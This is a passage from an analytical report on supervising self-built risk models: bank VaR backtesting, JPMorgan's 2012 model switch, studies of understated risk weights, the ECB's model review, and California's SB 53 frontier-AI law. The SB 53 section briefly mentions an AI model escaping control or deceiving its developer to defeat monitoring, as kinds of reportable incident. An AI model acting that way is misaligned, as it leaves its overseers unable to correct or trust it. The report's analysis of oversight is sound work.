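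These faulty models are worse than their percentages suggest. If trading results follow a bell curve, a forecast that covers 99% of days has to be nearly 25% larger than one that covers 97%. A bank whose model covers only 97% therefore has a VaR about a fifth too low, yet it has roughly a one-in-eight chance of passing the year without any consequence. The test misses such banks this often even with 250 results a year, far more results than anyone could expect to have for catastrophic harm from AI.

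The probabilities also assume that exceptions are independent. In a crisis they tend to cluster, so a sound model can have several within two weeks. If markets stay calm, a model's faults can go unnoticed for years.

### What a bad result cost the bank

The Committee chose the increases in the multiplier to bring a weak model roughly back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that a model covers 98% of days. If losses follow a bell curve, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4.

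In the yellow zone, the statistics alone could not settle whether the increase was warranted, so the supervisor was supposed to apply it unless the bank could show that it was not. The bank had to document each exception, and the decision depended partly on the cause. If an overseas office had reported its positions incorrectly, or a computer had miscalculated volatility, the increase should apply and the model might need substantial repair. The increase should also apply if the model was imprecise and its errors were unusually common. A sudden burst of market volatility that nearly every model failed to predict was a better reason not to apply it. The supervisor could also consider how far each loss had exceeded the forecast, which the number of exceptions does not show.

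Ten exceptions automatically raised the capital multiplier to four, with very rare exemptions for events such as an abrupt change in market behavior. The supervisor also had to investigate, and the bank had to start improving its model immediately. For the most serious faults, the supervisor could stop the bank from using the model to calculate its capital requirement.

The Committee's own probabilities suggest that the higher multiplier was not quite enough to make understating risk unprofitable. If results follow a bell curve and the supervisor applies every increase in the table, a model that covers 97% of days has an average multiplier of about 3.63, compared with 3.05 for a sound model. Its VaR is 19% too low, so the higher multiplier removes most of the reward for this small understatement but still leaves the bank with about 4% less capital than it should have.

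The higher multiplier does much less to correct a large understatement of risk. A model that reports half the true VaR will almost certainly reach the red zone within a year, which raises the multiplier from three to four. The bank's capital would then be twice the true VaR, about a third less than the three times it would hold with a sound model. Correcting an error of that size depends on whether the supervisor makes the bank fix or abandon the model, and how quickly.

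The Basel Committee carried the framework into Basel II as an annex and kept it in the *Application Guidance* that took effect in December 2019. So the rules that applied to banks' trading models in 2012 relied on it.

### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, which gain or lose value as companies become more or less likely to default. According to a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012, measured by the face value of the debt that the contracts referred to.

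In January 2012, the portfolio's growing VaR pushed the whole bank over its internal limit for four days in a row. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the limit. The bank was already preparing a new VaR model for the office, which its risk staff estimated would cut the office's figure by 44%. The bank switched to the new model at the end of the month. The office's reported VaR fell by about half and the breach ended, although the traders kept adding to their positions.

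The staff involved wanted a new model partly because of the breach, but also because they thought the old one overstated the portfolio's risk and because new Basel rules on trading risk were going to require changes anyway. But the bank's management task force, which reported in January 2013, found serious faults in how the office built the new model. Its developer had never built a VaR model before and got little support. Staff ran the calculation through a chain of spreadsheets, copying and pasting data from one to the next.

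Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) cited a formula error from the task force's report as an example of a very common problem. The formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum. Since the sum is twice the average, every change came out at half its true size. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet divided 10 by 210 and got 4.8%, instead of dividing 10 by 105 and getting 9.5%. The task force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR.

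To catch such errors, JPMorgan required a Model Review Group, separate from the investment office, to approve the model before use. The task force found that the office had pressed the group to finish, and that this pressure may have made the group hurry and become more willing to overlook operational faults. The group accepted only limited backtesting and did not question the results enough. It knew about the manual spreadsheets and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate them, which the office never did.

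The bank first reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office for the first quarter of 2012. In May, it went back to its old model and restated the figure as $129 million. Losses on the portfolio reached about $6.2 billion by the end of the year, almost fifty times the larger figure. Even a correct VaR would not have forecast losses of that size, because VaR estimates the loss on a bad day and these losses built up over months in positions too large to sell quickly.

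The office also breached risk limits other than VaR. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and managers often responded by raising the limit or disputing the measure. They might have responded the same way to a correct VaR figure. JPMorgan Chase itself, in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), described the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems in the first quarter as poor. The faulty model still made it easier for the office to continue, because it removed a breach that had already reached the chief executive.

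### What the OCC had to approve

The OCC, which supervised JPMorgan's main bank, had examiners working there permanently. Whether the bank needed the OCC's approval for a VaR model depended on how it used the model. The Basel standard required a supervisor's explicit approval to use a model for calculating capital. The bank also used VaR for its internal trading limits and its reports to investors. For those uses, US supervisors relied on their 2011 guidance on model risk, which did not require official permission. The new model affected the January breach through the internal limits. The bank put the model into use with the Model Review Group's approval and did not wait for the OCC's.

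US regulators set out banks' duties for capital models in a rule that took effect on 1 January 2013, after JPMorgan's loss. Under the rule, a bank needs its supervisor's written approval before it first uses an internal model to calculate capital for trading risk. It only has to notify the supervisor of later material changes, as with credit models. Even if the rule had applied to the model switch in January 2012, JPMorgan would only have had to notify the OCC, which would have had no automatic power to delay the change.

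The OCC might not have used such a notice well. The Senate subcommittee found that the agency already had risk reports from the bank showing the limit breaches but did not investigate them. The bank also omitted important data on the investment office from its regular reports, and the examiners did not insist on getting it. They began asking about the portfolio in April, after newspapers reported that a London trader's positions were moving the market. The bank reassured them, and they considered the matter closed until the losses grew sharply in May.

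In January 2013, the OCC ordered JPMorgan to correct its risk management, including how it developed and approved models. In September, the OCC imposed a $300 million penalty, part of about $920 million that four US and British authorities collected from the bank that month.

Even a thorough OCC review of an excellent model would not have helped once the bank stopped using that model. Supervisors therefore need a way to decide which model changes to review. The Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any model that materially lowers reported risk or required capital when a bank starts using it. This test is practical because examiners can apply it without understanding the model's mathematics. An examiner could have seen that the office's VaR had halved while its positions grew, and asked for an explanation before accepting the new figure.

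The European rules on changes to credit models use a similar trigger, but they keep the old model in use during the review even if it is faulty. Supervisors could reduce this problem by letting the bank run both models and apply the stricter result until they decide. JPMorgan could then have introduced its model in January, but the breach would have remained.

### Permission for each trading desk

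A test of the whole bank can miss an error in one part of it. Suppose one desk's model reports half the desk's true VaR, and the rest of the bank, whose model is sound, carries twice as much risk as that desk. If the two sets of results are independent and normally distributed, the desk would have about 31 exceptions a year, but the bank as a whole would have only about four and would stay in the green zone 63% of the time.

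The Basel Committee's revised rules for trading risk, agreed in 2016 and amended in 2019, deal with this by requiring approval at two levels. The bank needs permission to use internal models, and each trading desk must also qualify. A desk is a group of traders with a defined business and its own managers. If a desk stops qualifying, the bank calculates that desk's capital under the standardised approach while its other desks keep their models. A supervisor can withdraw permission for a bad model without moving the whole bank to the standardised approach, which makes the threat of withdrawal more credible.

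The new rules base the capital charge on expected shortfall instead of VaR. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of outcomes, so the size of extreme losses now affects the charge. The backtests still use VaR. A desk loses its permission to use the model if it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% forecast in a year, or more than 30 to its 97.5% forecast. The first limit is generous, since by the Committee's 1996 figures a model that covers only 97% of days would stay within it in 96% of years. The limit should still catch a badly wrong model, such as one that reports half the true VaR. The bank-wide backtest also continues, and too many exceptions still raise the multiplier. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on Use of the Internal Models Approach* covers how to choose the trading results for the desk-level comparison.

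Each desk must also pass a profit-and-loss attribution test. Risk models often simplify a portfolio so that they can run thousands of scenarios, and the simplified version may not capture how some of a desk's positions behave. The test uses the day's market movements to compare the risk model's daily profit or loss with the figure from the bank's full pricing systems. Both figures assume that the desk kept its positions unchanged, so they exclude fees and new trades.

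The bank calculates two statistics over 250 days. The first is the correlation between the rankings of the two series, which shows whether the model's good and bad days match the real ones. A desk needs at least 0.80 for the green zone and falls into the red zone below 0.70. The second is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It must be no more than 0.09 for the green zone, and a gap above 0.12 puts the desk in the red zone. A desk in neither zone pays a surcharge, and one in the red zone moves to the standardised approach.

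The two statistics detect different errors. If a model halved every profit and loss, the rankings would match and the correlation would be 1, but the gap between the distributions would be about 0.16 for normally distributed profits and losses, well into the red zone. A spreadsheet error like JPMorgan's would make the model fail the test if it affected the model's daily profit figures. If it affected only the history of volatility behind the VaR forecast, detecting it would depend on the backtest.

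Approving and testing every desk separately is much more work for the bank and its supervisor, and countries have adopted the new rules slowly. The Basel Committee first set a start date of 2019, then moved it to January 2022 and, during the Covid-19 pandemic, to January 2023. Canada and Japan introduced their versions around the start of 2024. In June 2025, the European Commission postponed the EU's start to January 2027, and in July the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed delaying the part on internal models until January 2028. US regulators were still revising the capital rules in 2026.

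## How approved credit models performed and what re-checking them took

By the early 2010s, banks had used approved credit models long enough for economists to study the results. Researchers using three different datasets found signs that banks underreported risk, and that the banks with the most to gain from underreporting did it the most. The European Central Bank (ECB) then spent about five years re-examining models that supervisors had already approved. Its review is the most detailed public account of what approval had missed and what a thorough check requires.

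### German loans inside and outside the models

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. A bank with permission to use IRB moved its loans over in stages, so for several years it could have some loans to companies under its own models and others under the standardised approach. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares the two groups using records of individual German loans.

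In a 2016 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues reported that actual default rates exceeded the banks' regulatory estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. That is a large error when the estimate may be only about 1%. On the €100 million company loan from the earlier example, a bank that reports a PD of 0.5% holds a quarter less capital than it should if the true PD is 1%, and a third less if it is 1.5%.

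An excess of defaults in these years does not prove that a model is bad, because the PD should reflect a long-run average and even a sound model would have predicted too few defaults during the financial crisis. But in the first version of their paper, from 2014, Behn and colleagues found that loans made under the models had higher default and loss rates than loans made under the standardised approach, even though the modelled loans had lower risk weights and so less capital behind them. The crisis cannot easily explain this difference, because it hit both groups.

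The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they made under the models. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew about the extra risk. If so, the use test failed at its main purpose, because the banks were lending on a higher estimate of risk than the one they reported. The higher rates were not in themselves a breach, since banks could use different estimates for pricing if they justified them. But a supervisor who looked only at the regulatory estimates would have missed this sign of extra risk.

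Part of this pattern could arise without any dishonesty. If a model makes random errors in both directions, the loans it wrongly rates as safe need little capital, so they look unusually profitable and the bank makes more of them. Those loans then default more often than the model predicts. The published version of the study adds evidence that incentives mattered, because underreporting was more pronounced at banks that gained more from it. That fits deliberate understatement better than random error, though a bank that badly wants a lower capital requirement will also try harder to make loans that the model wrongly rates as safe.

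Either explanation is awkward for a supervisor, because approval relies on a model's record with past loans, many of which the bank made before its capital depended on the model. Once it does, the bank has a reason to change which loans it makes, and a previously accurate model may not be accurate for the new ones.

Behn and colleagues also found that large banks' capital charges fell and that these banks expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted the models. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. Their results support the criticism of the models better than they support the case for simpler rules. Banks had also exploited the simple risk weights of 1988, and comparing loans within a mixed system cannot show how banks would have behaved if every loan had been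 under the standardised approach.

### Risk weights before and after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied whole banks instead of single loans. They followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries, all of which eventually received permission to use IRB, and measured each bank's ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets. If this ratio drops from 50% to 45% at a bank with €500 billion of assets, its risk-weighted assets fall from €250 billion to €225 billion, and its 8% minimum capital requirement falls from €20 billion to €18 billion.

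The ratio fell after approval, for at least four possible reasons: the bank may have moved into safer assets, its model may have measured risk more accurately than the old flat weights, the model may have contained honest mistakes, or the bank may have manipulated it. The Basel Committee had wanted some reduction as a reward for better risk management, so the fall alone is little help in telling these explanations apart.

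Mariathasan and Merrouche therefore controlled for the mix of assets and looked at where the fall in risk weights was largest. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* reports that modelling choices or better measurement alone could not explain the fall. It was especially large at weakly capitalised banks, and was also larger in countries with a weak legal framework for supervision and in countries where supervisors oversaw many banks with approved models.

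Risk weights fell further where the supervisor had more models to check. Of all the findings about approved models, this one comes closest to testing supervision itself, because better risk measurement by banks would not obviously explain it. However, the sample is only 21 countries, and those with many model-using banks differ from the rest in other ways, such as the size and structure of their banking systems. The result is what one would expect if supervisors were overstretched, but it does not show that more examiners would have removed the difference.

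The evidence on weak banks has a similar limit. A bank short of capital has a legitimate reason to favour safer borrowers, and that change will not show on a balance sheet that lists only broad types of asset. In VoxEU's *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, Mariathasan and Merrouche describe their work as a first step towards separating accidental underestimation from strategic modelling, which seems about right.

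The Basel Committee reached a milder conclusion in its own 2013 study. Using data on more than 100 large banks, the Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in their average risk weights to real differences in the risk of their assets. For example, a bank that mainly issues mortgages should have lower risk weights than one that lends to small companies. The rest of the variation came from differences in practice, including choices that national supervisors had permitted.

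The Committee also asked 32 banks for their estimates on a common set of borrowers, which removed real differences in risk. It then calculated how far the remaining differences would move a bank's capital ratio from a benchmark of 10%. For most of the banks, the ratio would move by less than one percentage point, but an outlier could report as little as 8% or as much as 12% where a typical bank would report 10% for the same loans.

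This is a good reply to the claim that every difference in risk weights is evidence of manipulation, but a weaker one to the German findings, which compare banks' estimates with actual defaults. If every bank understated its risk by the same amount, a study of variation between banks would not reveal the problem.

### Several banks, one borrower

Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that each provide part of the same loan. Each bank separately estimates the borrower's probability of default (PD). Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared these estimates within US syndicates, so differences between borrowers could not explain why the banks' estimates differed.

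Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. This held after they allowed for each bank's usual level of optimism, so the same bank tended to report less risk when its own capital was lower. The effect was greater for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves the most capital or is hardest for an outsider to dispute.

In the 2014 version, Plosser and Santos found that the average PD across a portfolio could differ between banks by as much as one percentage point. Reporting a PD of 1% instead of 2% would cut the capital required for the €100 million loan by about a fifth.

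The study also compared the estimates with the interest rates on the loans. Estimates that contain real information about risk should help explain those rates. The estimates of banks with little capital explained them less well than those of banks with plenty. Because the banks with little capital needed lower estimates, the difference is unlikely to be accidental, so this study offers the strongest evidence of motive among the three.

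The paper provides less evidence about approval. Its first version appeared in December 2014, the year the first US banking groups began using approved models. Most of the US groups' estimates in that version therefore probably came from the parallel run, when a low estimate did not yet reduce a bank's required capital. Banks still had a reason to keep their estimates low, since the models they were testing would later help set their capital requirements.

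### No group of banks with unapproved models

Measuring the effect of approval would require comparing approved banks with similar banks that used their own models to set capital without approval. No such banks existed, because Basel II required permission everywhere. The German study compares using models with not using them. Mariathasan and Merrouche compare banks before and after permission, but by then the supervisor had checked the model and the model had also begun to determine the bank's capital. Plosser and Santos compare banks with one another.

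All three therefore measure how banks behaved under the whole arrangement of models, capital incentives and supervision. They cannot show how much worse the models would have been if supervisors had not checked them. Supervisors may have rejected poor models or made banks fix them before applying, and those successes would not appear in data on the models that banks went on to use. Approval may also have done harm by making weak estimates seem more reliable than they were. The results show only that approval did not stop banks from understating risk, not that it made no difference.

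A second inspection gives a different kind of evidence, because it shows which faults got past the first one.

### The ECB reopens approved models

The ECB took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014. It inherited models approved over several years by national supervisors, each of which had interpreted the rules in its own way. At the start of 2016, it began reviewing whether the models complied with the law and whether their results were reliable and comparable.

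The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes how the ECB and national supervisors carried out the review. They prepared for more than a year, writing a standard set of data requests, a common inspection method and a guide to how the ECB understood the legal requirements, so that teams in different countries would test the same things. Inspections ran from the second quarter of 2017 to the end of 2019. Experts from the ECB and from a country other than the bank's own then checked each inspection report for consistency, and specialists compared the reports across banks, which sometimes produced more findings. The pandemic delayed the resulting decisions by about six months, and the project closed in the second quarter of 2021.

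The review covered 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of all banks the ECB supervises directly. Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations and graded each fault from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact). In the table, "severe" means F3 or F4.

| Models | Investigations | Share with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and smaller companies | 85 | 67% on the probability of default; 95% on the loss given default, where inspectors reviewed it |
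| Loans to larger companies and banks, and specialised lending | 76 | 96% on these two estimates |
| Trading risk | 31 | About 60% on the value-at-risk method |
| Counterparty risk (the risk that the other side of a derivatives contract fails to pay) | 8 | 60% on validation and governance |

The review produced more than 5,800 findings, an average of 29 per investigation. About 30% of them were severe, or about nine per investigation.

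These figures overstate the faults of the average model. There were too many credit models to inspect them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the largest exposures or appeared to perform worst. The selected models still accounted for 66% of the relevant lending, so the problems were not limited to a small part of it.

The ECB says that some findings arose because national authorities had interpreted the requirements differently, or because nobody had explained clearly how to apply them. In other cases, the inspectors measured banks against draft European standards that were not yet binding. A bank could therefore have followed its national supervisor's advice and still have received many findings, so the total does not measure how many mistakes the earlier supervisors made.

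### What the inspectors found

Many of the errors were simple. To estimate a probability of default (PD), a bank has to calculate the long-run average of its yearly default rates. In an ECB example, a bank's loan book grows over seven years, from 500 borrowers with 25 defaults in the first year to 2,400 borrowers with 55 defaults in the last. The average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1%. Some banks instead divided total defaults by total borrowers over the seven years, which gives 2.7% because it puts more weight on the later years, when the bank had more borrowers and a lower default rate. A bank that expands in good times will nearly always get a lower estimate this way.

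Other banks counted customers who had neither a loan nor a credit line. Such customers are less likely to default, so including them lowers the default rate.

The choice of years mattered more. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005 to 2017 but only 0.8% over 2013 to 2017, because the shorter period leaves out the crisis. Five years is the legal minimum, so a bank could present the lower rate as compliant. On the €100 million loan, the lower rate would cut the capital requirement from about €8.6 million to €6.8 million. The law also requires the period to be representative, and the ECB told banks that could not show this to justify the period or change it.

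Estimates of loss given default were worse than estimates of the probability of default. To estimate loss given default, a bank has to follow each defaulted loan for years, record what it recovers, and discount those payments to the date of default. If it recovers €35 of a €100 loan over the second, third and fourth years, discounting at 5.5% a year gives a loss of 69.5%, while discounting at 2% gives 66.7%. In every investigation of these estimates for loans to households and smaller companies, inspectors criticised how past losses were calculated. For loans to large companies and banks, the problem was scarce data, because few of these borrowers default. Some inspected banks had based their loss estimates on data that did not represent their borrowers, or had not used actual losses.

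Inspectors could detect these problems without advanced mathematics, but they needed access to the bank's records. An inspector who saw only a written description of the method might read that the bank used its "long-run average default rate" and find nothing to question. Repeating the calculation from the records would reveal the mistake. The ECB concluded that on-site inspections, though expensive, were the most effective way to find weaknesses and should remain the preferred method for in-depth checks.

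The review also examined how 55 of the banks governed their credit models, using questionnaires, documents and short visits. All 55 received letters, which listed a total of 639 departures from the ECB's reading of the rules. The largest group, 132, concerned how banks used the models. At two thirds of the banks, certain internal processes took no account of the IRB estimates, especially debt collection and the early-warning systems that flag borrowers in trouble. The ECB only encouraged banks to use the estimates in these processes, so this was not necessarily a breach of the use test. It suggests, however, that many banks ran part of their lending business without the estimates they used to calculate capital requirements.

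Outright breaches were much rarer. The ECB issued 45 binding findings on governance to 21 banks, and 14 of those findings concerned internal validation, more than any other subject. At some banks the validators were not independent enough, and many banks had not set proper numerical thresholds for deciding when a model had failed a test. Some internal audit departments lacked the people or skills to review the models. Supervisors who visit every few years depend on a bank's own validators and auditors to catch bad models between visits.

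### The effect on capital

The ECB let the banks keep using their models to calculate capital requirements, provided they corrected the faults, and in many cases it added restrictions in the meantime.

The follow-up consisted of 253 legal decisions, 55 of which the ECB was still preparing when it published the results. About three quarters of the 253 contained at least one limitation, which restricts a model or adjusts its output, for instance by adding a margin to every PD, until the bank has fixed the model. Where the ECB doubted a bank's loss estimates in general and could not quantify the error, it typically kept them at or above the values that regulators set for the foundation version of IRB. In a few cases it also doubted the PDs, and required at least as much capital as the standardised approach would.

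A supervisor can impose such a floor more easily than it can withdraw a large bank's model. The floor protects creditors immediately and lets the bank decide whether repairing the model is worth the money. For that reason, the ECB considered floors less severe than revoking permission. Repairs were slow. A quarter of the deadlines were under 12 months, more than 40% were between 12 and 18 months, and the rest were longer.

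The ECB estimated that the decisions raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, banks would need €22 billion more capital for this increase. The ratio of highest-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell by 0.51 percentage points at the median bank and by 0.71 points on average. Risk-weighted assets rose by 10% in the median investigation but by 26% on average, which means a few models produced very large increases.

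The 12% increase is large, but it measures what the ECB chose to require after re-checking the models, not how much banks had been understating their risks. Some of it came from model changes that banks had requested, since the ECB combined 81 of the 200 investigations with reviews of such requests. Some came from floors that the ECB set cautiously because it could not measure the error. The review also did not cover the credit models that the ECB had ranked as less important, so the figure leaves out any understatement in those.

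For trading models, the ECB adjusted the capital multiplier described earlier, which starts at three. It added to this base according to the number and severity of a bank's uncorrected faults. The addition averaged 0.63 across 30 banks for ordinary value at risk. The multiplier ended up higher than before for half the banks and stayed the same or fell for the rest. Unlike backtesting, this method lets an inspector raise a bank's capital requirement for a weakness before it shows up in the results.

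The ECB also claims that the review made banks' results more comparable. It simulated the effect of its limitations on loss estimates for loans to large companies and banks, and the estimates moved closer together. Much of this convergence follows automatically from applying the same floor to many banks. The estimates can converge without any of the models getting better at predicting losses, and testing whether they have improved would require waiting for more defaults.

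### Inspectors, consultants and fees

Digital Finance Analytics' *EU Defends Use of Banks’ Internal Capital Models*, which reproduces an ECB explanation of the project, reports that close to 100 ECB and national supervisors were involved. They also needed help from consultants, who worked in the inspection teams, the project office and the groups that developed the methods.

In 2018, the ECB spent €45.7 million on outside support for the review. This was 60% of its spending on supervisory consultants and almost 9% of its total supervisory spending of €517.8 million. In 2019, it spent another €34.9 million, out of total supervisory spending of €537.0 million. Outside support over the two years came to €80.6 million, or about €400,000 for each of the 200 investigations. These figures exclude supervisors' salaries and all spending in 2016 and 2017. *TRIM*, an opinion column in GlobalCapital,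 forecast that the review would take up 15% of the 2017 supervision budget.

Banks paid for the ECB's review of their internal models through the annual fees that finance its supervision. Central Banking's *Internal model review is ECB’s second-largest supervisory project, Nouy says* (2017) reported that these fees rose 10% in 2017, partly to fund the review. A public authority that can charge the firms it supervises does not have to ask a legislature for more money each time it wants to examine them more closely.

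Money did not solve the staff shortage. In 2017, the ECB had 1,028.5 approved full-time posts in its core supervisory departments, and national authorities supplied most of the staff for inspections. Yet the ECB planned fewer other on-site inspections, 157 compared with 185 in 2016, and attributed the drop partly to the priority it gave the review. Supervisors launched 92 of the review's investigations that year and 70 separate model investigations, 37 of them on site. Banks also kept changing their models, and those changes still needed approval.

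A consulting firm that helps to inspect a bank's model may hope to sell the same bank advice on how to fix it. The ECB checked for conflicting engagements before it assigned a firm to an investigation. Its contracts also required firms to keep the inspection teams separate from their other work and to observe a cooling-off period after the project. These measures limit the conflict of interest, but the supervisor still depends on the consultants' knowledge, which it loses when the contract ends.

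The ECB admits that even before the review it lacked enough inspectors for banks' routine approval requests. The review then made the queue longer, because banks also needed permission for material corrections. At the same time, new European rules on credit models were forcing banks to make further changes. In 2019, the ECB's Supervisory Board approved a plan to add inspectors and reduce the demand for full inspections. The plan included setting stricter priorities, developing lighter procedures for less important models, and encouraging banks to use fewer models.

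Consultancy spending fell once the work ended. Debrecen Sun's *ECB supervisory fees at €514.3 million for 2020* puts it at €30.4 million for 2020, less than half the previous year's figure. But the ECB still needed the expertise. In its reply to the EU's auditors, seven years after the project began, the ECB (2023) reported 43 new permanent posts for 2023 to replace consultants in inspections and model investigations, with more to follow in 2024 and 2025.

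### Floors, bans and faster approval

In December 2017, while the ECB was inspecting models, the Basel Committee agreed on the last part of Basel III, the reforms that followed the financial crisis. This part reduced how much banks' capital requirements could depend on internal models.

Some of the changes restrict what a bank can put into the formula. Input floors raised the minimum PD for company loans from 0.03% to 0.05% and set a minimum loss given default of 25% for unsecured company loans where banks may still estimate it themselves. If nothing else in the formula changed, the new PD floor would raise the capital requirement for a €100 million loan to the safest kind of company from €1.16 million to €1.57 million. Banks may no longer estimate loss given default themselves for loans to large companies and other banks, where the ECB's inspectors found the least data. The Committee also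 dropped the general multiplier of 1.06.

Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not be less than 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. A bank with €100 billion under that approach must therefore count at least €72.5 billion, even if its models produce €60 billion. The EU began phasing in the floor at 50% in January 2025 and is due to reach the full level in 2030.

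The floors limit the damage from a bad model even if no one finds the fault, which matters when inspectors are scarce. They also weaken the incentive to measure risk accurately, which was the original justification for internal models. Once a bank is at the output floor, a lower risk estimate saves it no capital, whether the estimate is accurate or understated.

The Committee abandoned internal models altogether for operational risk, which is the risk of losses from failed systems, fraud, lawsuits and other mishaps. Basel II had let banks with permission model this risk and required them to estimate a loss so large that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The losses that matter most for such an estimate are rare and have little in common with one another, so banks with similar businesses could reach very different figures, and supervisors had little evidence for choosing between them.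 The Committee replaced the models with a standard formula based mainly on the size of a bank's business, with an adjustment for its past losses where national authorities apply one. The ECB left operational risk models out of its review because it expected them to disappear.

The EU has otherwise kept credit models and tried to supervise them more consistently. In July 2025 the ECB revised its guide to reflect the new capital rules and added expectations for models that use machine learning. By then it was also trying to approve models faster, as part of a wider effort to simplify its supervision. Faster approvals could miss simple errors like those found in the review years, which only a patient inspector would have caught, but delay also keeps faulty models in use.

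In July 2023, US regulators proposed a more radical change, which would have ended the use of banks' own models for credit-risk capital and kept internal models only for trading risk. Banks opposed the proposal, mainly because of how much total capital it would have required, and regulators replaced it with a new one in 2026. Under the 2013 rules, large American banks already had less to gain from credit models than European banks did.

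## California, New York and Illinois: frameworks that developers write and apply themselves

A bank that wanted to use IRB had to convince its supervisor that it met minimum requirements written by regulators. California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to write their own rules. These framework laws penalise a developer that fails to publish or follow its rules, but the developer decides how strict they are. By December 2026 only California's law was in force.

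### Whom California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) puts companies in the two tiers described earlier, frontier developers and large frontier developers. The computing threshold includes computing used for later fine-tuning, so a company can cross it by training an existing model further. The $500 million revenue threshold includes affiliates' revenue.

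California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report with each new model and to report serious incidents. It also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk and retaliation against whistleblowers. The framework requirement and the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller developer, such as one with $400 million of revenue, would break the law by concealing an incident, but SB 53 provides no fine for it.

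The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a model that helps with weapons, escapes control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In every case, a single incident must cause enough casualties or damage to reach the law's threshold, so a model that helped defraud a million people separately would probably fall outside the definition, however large the total loss. The act also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

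### What a large developer must publish

A framework has to cover ten subjects. The most important is how the developer defines the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk. Others include the protective measures it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company, such as the model getting around oversight.

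The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a company that rarely uses outside evaluators could probably comply by explaining when it does and doesn't use them. An earlier draft would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

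The developer must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years.

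A model that only the developer's own staff use needs no transparency report. Instead, the developer sends summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. The developer sends them every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential. The act doesn't require the office to evaluate them, and it gives the office no power to order changes.

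### Incidents, false statements and whistleblowers

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Losing control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, that can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

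The ban on false statements covers materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Protected employees may warn the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed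 the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and normally share its reports with their directors every quarter.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, conceals an incident or fails to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer and a far smaller share for the biggest.

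### A lax threshold, published and obeyed

Suppose a large developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It asks 20 volunteers with no laboratory training to attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills, with the model's help. Its framework treats the model as a catastrophic risk only if at least 18 succeed. Twelve succeed, whereas almost nobody manages the task without the model. Many biologists would find that alarming, but the developer releases the model without extra safeguards because the result is below its threshold.

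| Duty under SB 53 | What the developer did | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe its risk thresholds | Published the threshold of 18 out of 20 | No |
| Follow its own framework | Released a model that was below the threshold | No |
| Summarise its tests and their results | Reported the trial and its outcome | No |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement | Wrote that the model was below its threshold | No |
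| Report critical safety incidents | Had none to report | No |
| Leave whistleblowers alone | Did so | No |

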